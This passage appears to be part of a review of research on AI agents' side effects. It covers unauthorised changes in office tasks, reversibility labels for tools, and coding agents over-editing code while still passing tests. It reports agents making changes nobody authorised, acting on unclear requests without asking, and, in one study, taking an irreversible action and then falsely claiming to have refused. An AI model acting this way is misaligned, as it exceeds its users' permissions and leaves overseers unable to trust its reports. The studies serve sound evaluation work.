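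*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change that the user did not authorise as a side effect. It tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of authorised changes. An extra comment on a linked ticket counts as a side effect even if it does no harm. A reply that the user asked for does not, although it would under an inaction baseline. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Most of these changes would go unnoticed in an ordinary test, because the agents had also done what the user wanted.

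The figures depend heavily on unclear requests. If a user asked for "Alice's Q3 Plan email" to go to a colleague and there were two such emails, the agent was instructed to ask which one. Agents acted without asking in 38.8% of such cases. Among the clear requests that agents completed successfully, only 4.1% involved an unauthorised change.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label each tool in a simulated office by the reversibility of its effects. The labels distinguish tools that only calculate, tools that read data, tools that make changes someone can correct later, and tools that make irreversible changes. Sending an email is irreversible because the recipient may already have read it. The agent must ask the user before any irreversible action. These labels replace relative reachability. A person judges reversibility once for each tool,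 so the agent doesn't have to calculate it for every state.

After training, small language models asked before using the irreversible tools they had practised with, but were much less cautious with new ones. They had linked the habit to the tools' names rather than to the danger. Adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little.

Other recent studies show why reversibility is hard to judge. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classes of reversibility for agents' actions. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) points out that even reading can be irreversible, when it removes a change that the agent would later have needed to make. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, found that some took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Evaluators therefore have to check agents' actions as well as their reports.

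Permission is a more practical baseline than the older ones because the changes a task requires usually fit on a short list, while the things an agent should leave alone are too many to list. However, the list specifies which objects the agent may change but not always by how much, so a coding agent with permission to edit a file can still rewrite far more of it than the task needs.

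## Tests of coding agents: changing more code than needed

A coding agent can fix a bug by changing one line or by rewriting most of the file. *Over-editing* means changing more of an existing program than the task needs. Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a shared program, have good reasons to dislike it, because they have to read every changed line and any of those lines may break something that used to work. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites earlier research in which larger changes took longer to review and the size of a change predicted defects.

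Developers often train coding agents by rewarding them for passing automated tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. A patch (a set of changes to a program) that passes the tests then earns the same reward whether it changes one line or sixty. The nurse's two dose schedules earned equal rewards for the same reason.

Tests also miss damage to anything they do not check. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a function that saved measurements of processor use, one record per line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fixed the function's bugs but also changed the output to a single list in another format. The tests still passed, but any other program that read the file line by line would have stopped working.

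### Bugs with a known smallest repair

Zhu and colleagues put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short, working Python functions, for example by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Undoing the bugs gave them a known minimal repair for each function. Half of these repairs change a single token (a name, number or symbol), and none changes more than two lines.

They measured over-editing by the excess

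d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where C is the function with the bug, G is the correct original and M is the model's repair. The distance d is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the minimal repair replaces one of them. A model that makes this repair and adds 50 tokens of its own has changed 51 tokens in a function that is now 150 tokens long. Its excess is 0.34 − 0.01 = 0.33.

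In one task, changing one line fixed an off-by-one boundary error. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Both versions passed all five tests. The researchers gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

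The measure agrees well with human judgement. Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of successful repairs without knowing which models had written them. When most of them preferred one repair for ease of review, that repair had the smaller excess in 95% of cases. For faithfulness to the original, the figure was 97%. But a large excess does not always mean over-editing. In another check, of 100 repairs with a high excess, one person found unnecessary changes in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes, and found 4 unclear.

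### An instruction to preserve the code

The researchers first asked each model to fix the function, then repeated the request with the added words "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table gives results for four models and the average over all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

| | Success, plain request | Success, with instruction | Excess, plain request | Excess, with instruction |
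|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 72.3% | 81.0% | 0.395 | 0.226 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 82.3% | 83.3% | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 85.8% | 87.7% | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 91.2% | 93.0% | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| **Average of all 50** | 81.5% | 83.7% | 0.195 | 0.131 |

The excess fell in all 50 combinations, and success rose in 40 of them. For a function of 100 tokens, the average fall is equivalent to adding about 15 unnecessary tokens instead of 25.

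The rise in success may not carry over to other tasks. Every function in this test was correct except for one or two small faults, so the instruction also gave the models a hint about where the problem lay. The same instruction could mislead them if the whole design of a function were wrong. Goel and colleagues cite another study from 2026 in which instructions to keep changes small barely helped when agents worked on whole software projects.

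### Putting the preference into training

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller repairs. A repair that passed the tests received a reward of 0.1 minus its excess change, and one that failed received −0.2. This works like an impact regulariser that uses the program the model received as its baseline and penalises only change beyond what the repair requires.

Without the allowance, the penalty could discourage necessary changes. If the smallest repair changed 35% of a function, even that repair would earn 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.25, which is less than the reward for failing. The allowance prevents this, but a designer can calculate it only for bugs with a known repair.

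The researchers varied the reward and tested the model on kinds of bug that were not in its training.

| Reward for | Success | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| **Passing the tests** | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| **Small edits** | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| **Both** | 78.2% | 0.050 |

When rewarded only for passing tests, the model still had a strong tendency to over-edit. Adding a penalty for larger edits removed most of this tendency without reducing success. Training with only the reward for small edits also produced many correct repairs, which the researchers attribute mainly to how they built the tasks. The results therefore do not show that the penalty would be harmless on tasks that need large edits.

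Supervised training, in which the model learned to copy minimal repairs, worked much less well than reinforcement learning on unfamiliar kinds of bug and on a general programming test. The supervised model repaired 93.2% of functions with familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% of those with unfamiliar ones, and its score on the general test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. The model trained by reinforcement learning repaired 80.2% of functions with familiar kinds of bug and 78.2% of those with unfamiliar ones, and its general score rose slightly to 33.2%. The supervised model seems to have learned to reverse particular bugs rather than to leave working code alone.

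The preference learned by reinforcement learning also carried over to real bugs in another language, Java. For a larger, 14-billion-parameter model, training reduced the excess from 0.105 to 0.074 and left the success rate almost unchanged, at only about 15%.

### Undoing real patches block by block

Goel and colleagues examined larger tasks, where nobody knows the smallest solution. They collected 7,660 successful runs by 18 models using GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Most of the runs were on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in Python projects. The other 932 were on tasks from DeepSWE, which are longer and cover several languages.

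The researchers split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, then undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. A block counted as necessary if undoing it made the tests fail. In an invented example, a function should return nothing when it receives an empty date. An agent adds the fix, a type check and a log message, and renames a variable. The tests fail only when the fix is undone, so one of the four blocks is necessary and the patch scores 0.25.

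On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers who originally solved the problems. But 61% of the agents' extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a maintainer may welcome. The ratio also exaggerates the difference because it leaves out the developers' tests, which the benchmark stores separately. Outside test files, the ratio was only 1.09.

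Agents' code was about as necessary as the developers', with average scores of 0.887 and 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more. The average scores are high partly because a patch with a single block of code automatically scores 1. Among patches with several blocks, agents scored about 0.75 and developers 0.73. Agents and developers also had similar scores on DeepSWE (0.797 and 0.785), but most of the extra edits there were code.

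Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making what they intended as the fix and only 4% while exploring or reproducing the problem, which means little of it was left over from debugging. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, and on SWE-bench Verified there was no clear relationship.

### Why a stricter check reverses the result

A block can be useful even if the tests pass without it, because tests do not cover every input. The researchers therefore had a language model write extra calls to the code. They ran these calls on the full patch, the patch without the block and the developer's patch. Under the stricter check, a block also counts as needed if undoing it changes the program's behaviour and the developer's patch behaves like the full patch.

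The stricter check treats developers and agents differently because it compares behaviour with the developer's patch. Suppose a developer added code to check for negative numbers, and no test covers it. Undoing that block makes the behaviour differ from the developer's patch, so the block counts as needed. If an agent adds the same kind of code to a problem that the developer solved without it, the block still counts as unneeded. The stricter check reclassified 84% of the developers' apparently unneeded blocks as needed, but only 35% of the agents'.

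| Blocks that count as needed | Developers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Those that the tests need** | 0.864 | 0.887 |
| **Also those that match the developer's behaviour** | 0.970 | 0.925 |
| **Also any others that change behaviour** | 0.970 | 0.978 |

The developers' score is the same in the last two rows because any behaviour change they made matches their own patch. The agents do worse than the developers only when the developers' patch is the standard.

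The stricter check found that 1,586 of the agents' code blocks, about a tenth of the total, changed the program's behaviour in a way the developer's solution did not. Some of these changes may be improvements, such as better error handling, but nobody had asked for them and a maintainer would have to review each one.

Removing all the code that seems unnecessary can also break a patch. Removing blocks that weren't needed to pass either the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests eliminated 67% of the unneeded code, but 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. Asking the models to review their own changes broke only 1.8% of patches but found 36% of the unneeded code.

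### Why the two studies differ

The 60-line repair of the one-line bug shows how both studies can be right. Zhu and colleagues count almost all of it as excess. If its lines form one continuous block, Goel and colleagues' method gives it a perfect score, because undoing the block brings the bug back. Their method detects unneeded blocks but not unneeded lines inside a needed block.

The tasks also differ. A function with one wrong symbol needs no new code, while a real problem in a large project may need several new functions, tests and an explanation for users. Finally, a known minimal repair is a much stricter standard than developers' changes, which also include code that the tests do not need. Together, the studies suggest that models often rewrite too much when a small repair is enough, but that on larger tasks most models leave no more removable code than people do.

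### Would a maintainer accept the change?

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three projects. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them, so their decisions varied considerably.

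After adjusting for this variation, METR found that the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their success rate on the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Their reasons included incorrect fixes, damage to other code and poor quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The study shows that tests miss much of what maintainers care about, but it doesn't show how much of that concerns the size of the change, because over-editing was not a separate category. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and the agents could not respond to criticism as a human contributor would.

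Maintainers may also reject some changes out of status quo bias, merely because the code is unfamiliar. A maintainer who knew that a rewrite would work correctly in every case would have much less reason to prefer a small repair, though she would still have to learn the new code. Her preference mainly protects the program from mistakes that neither she nor the tests can easily find.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the software company Cognition, grades coding agents partly on restraint. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers wrote the tasks and the conditions for accepting a solution. A condition can restrict which files the agent changes, limit the number of changed lines or require the change to stay inside one function. A solution that breaks an essential condition scores zero, even if it works. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8,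 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks.

The score also depends on correctness, style and the quality of the agent's own tests, so it does not show how often models fail because they change too much. In October 2026 Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0*, which again grades whether a maintainer would merge the change.

Maintainers sometimes want a more thorough change. In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output was correct, and this may have been the smaller edit. But if someone later changed where the function sends its output, these warnings would be split between two places. The maintainer therefore required the new function for the whole warning.

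### Written rules for models

AI companies also write this preference into the documents that describe how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce harm from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions are incomplete, an agent should fill in the details while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. OpenAI revised its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects again on October 29, 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

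*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, says that a user who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. The user can then decide how much the program should change.

The evidence that models follow such rules is mixed. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. In the office tasks described earlier, agents from several companies sometimes made unauthorised changes. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the excess for Anthropic's models without extended reasoning fell from 0.278 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.151 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.070 for Claude Opus 4.7. But much of that improvement came before Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, and better training data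 or methods could explain the rest. To measure the effect of the written rules, researchers would have to train the same model with and without them.

A general rule may not be enough to keep a model's edits small. OpenAI had already published its guidance on side effects when it released GPT-5.5, yet the model's average excess was about 0.30. Adding one clause to the user's request cut this almost by half, so GPT-5.5 could make smaller edits but did not do so by default.
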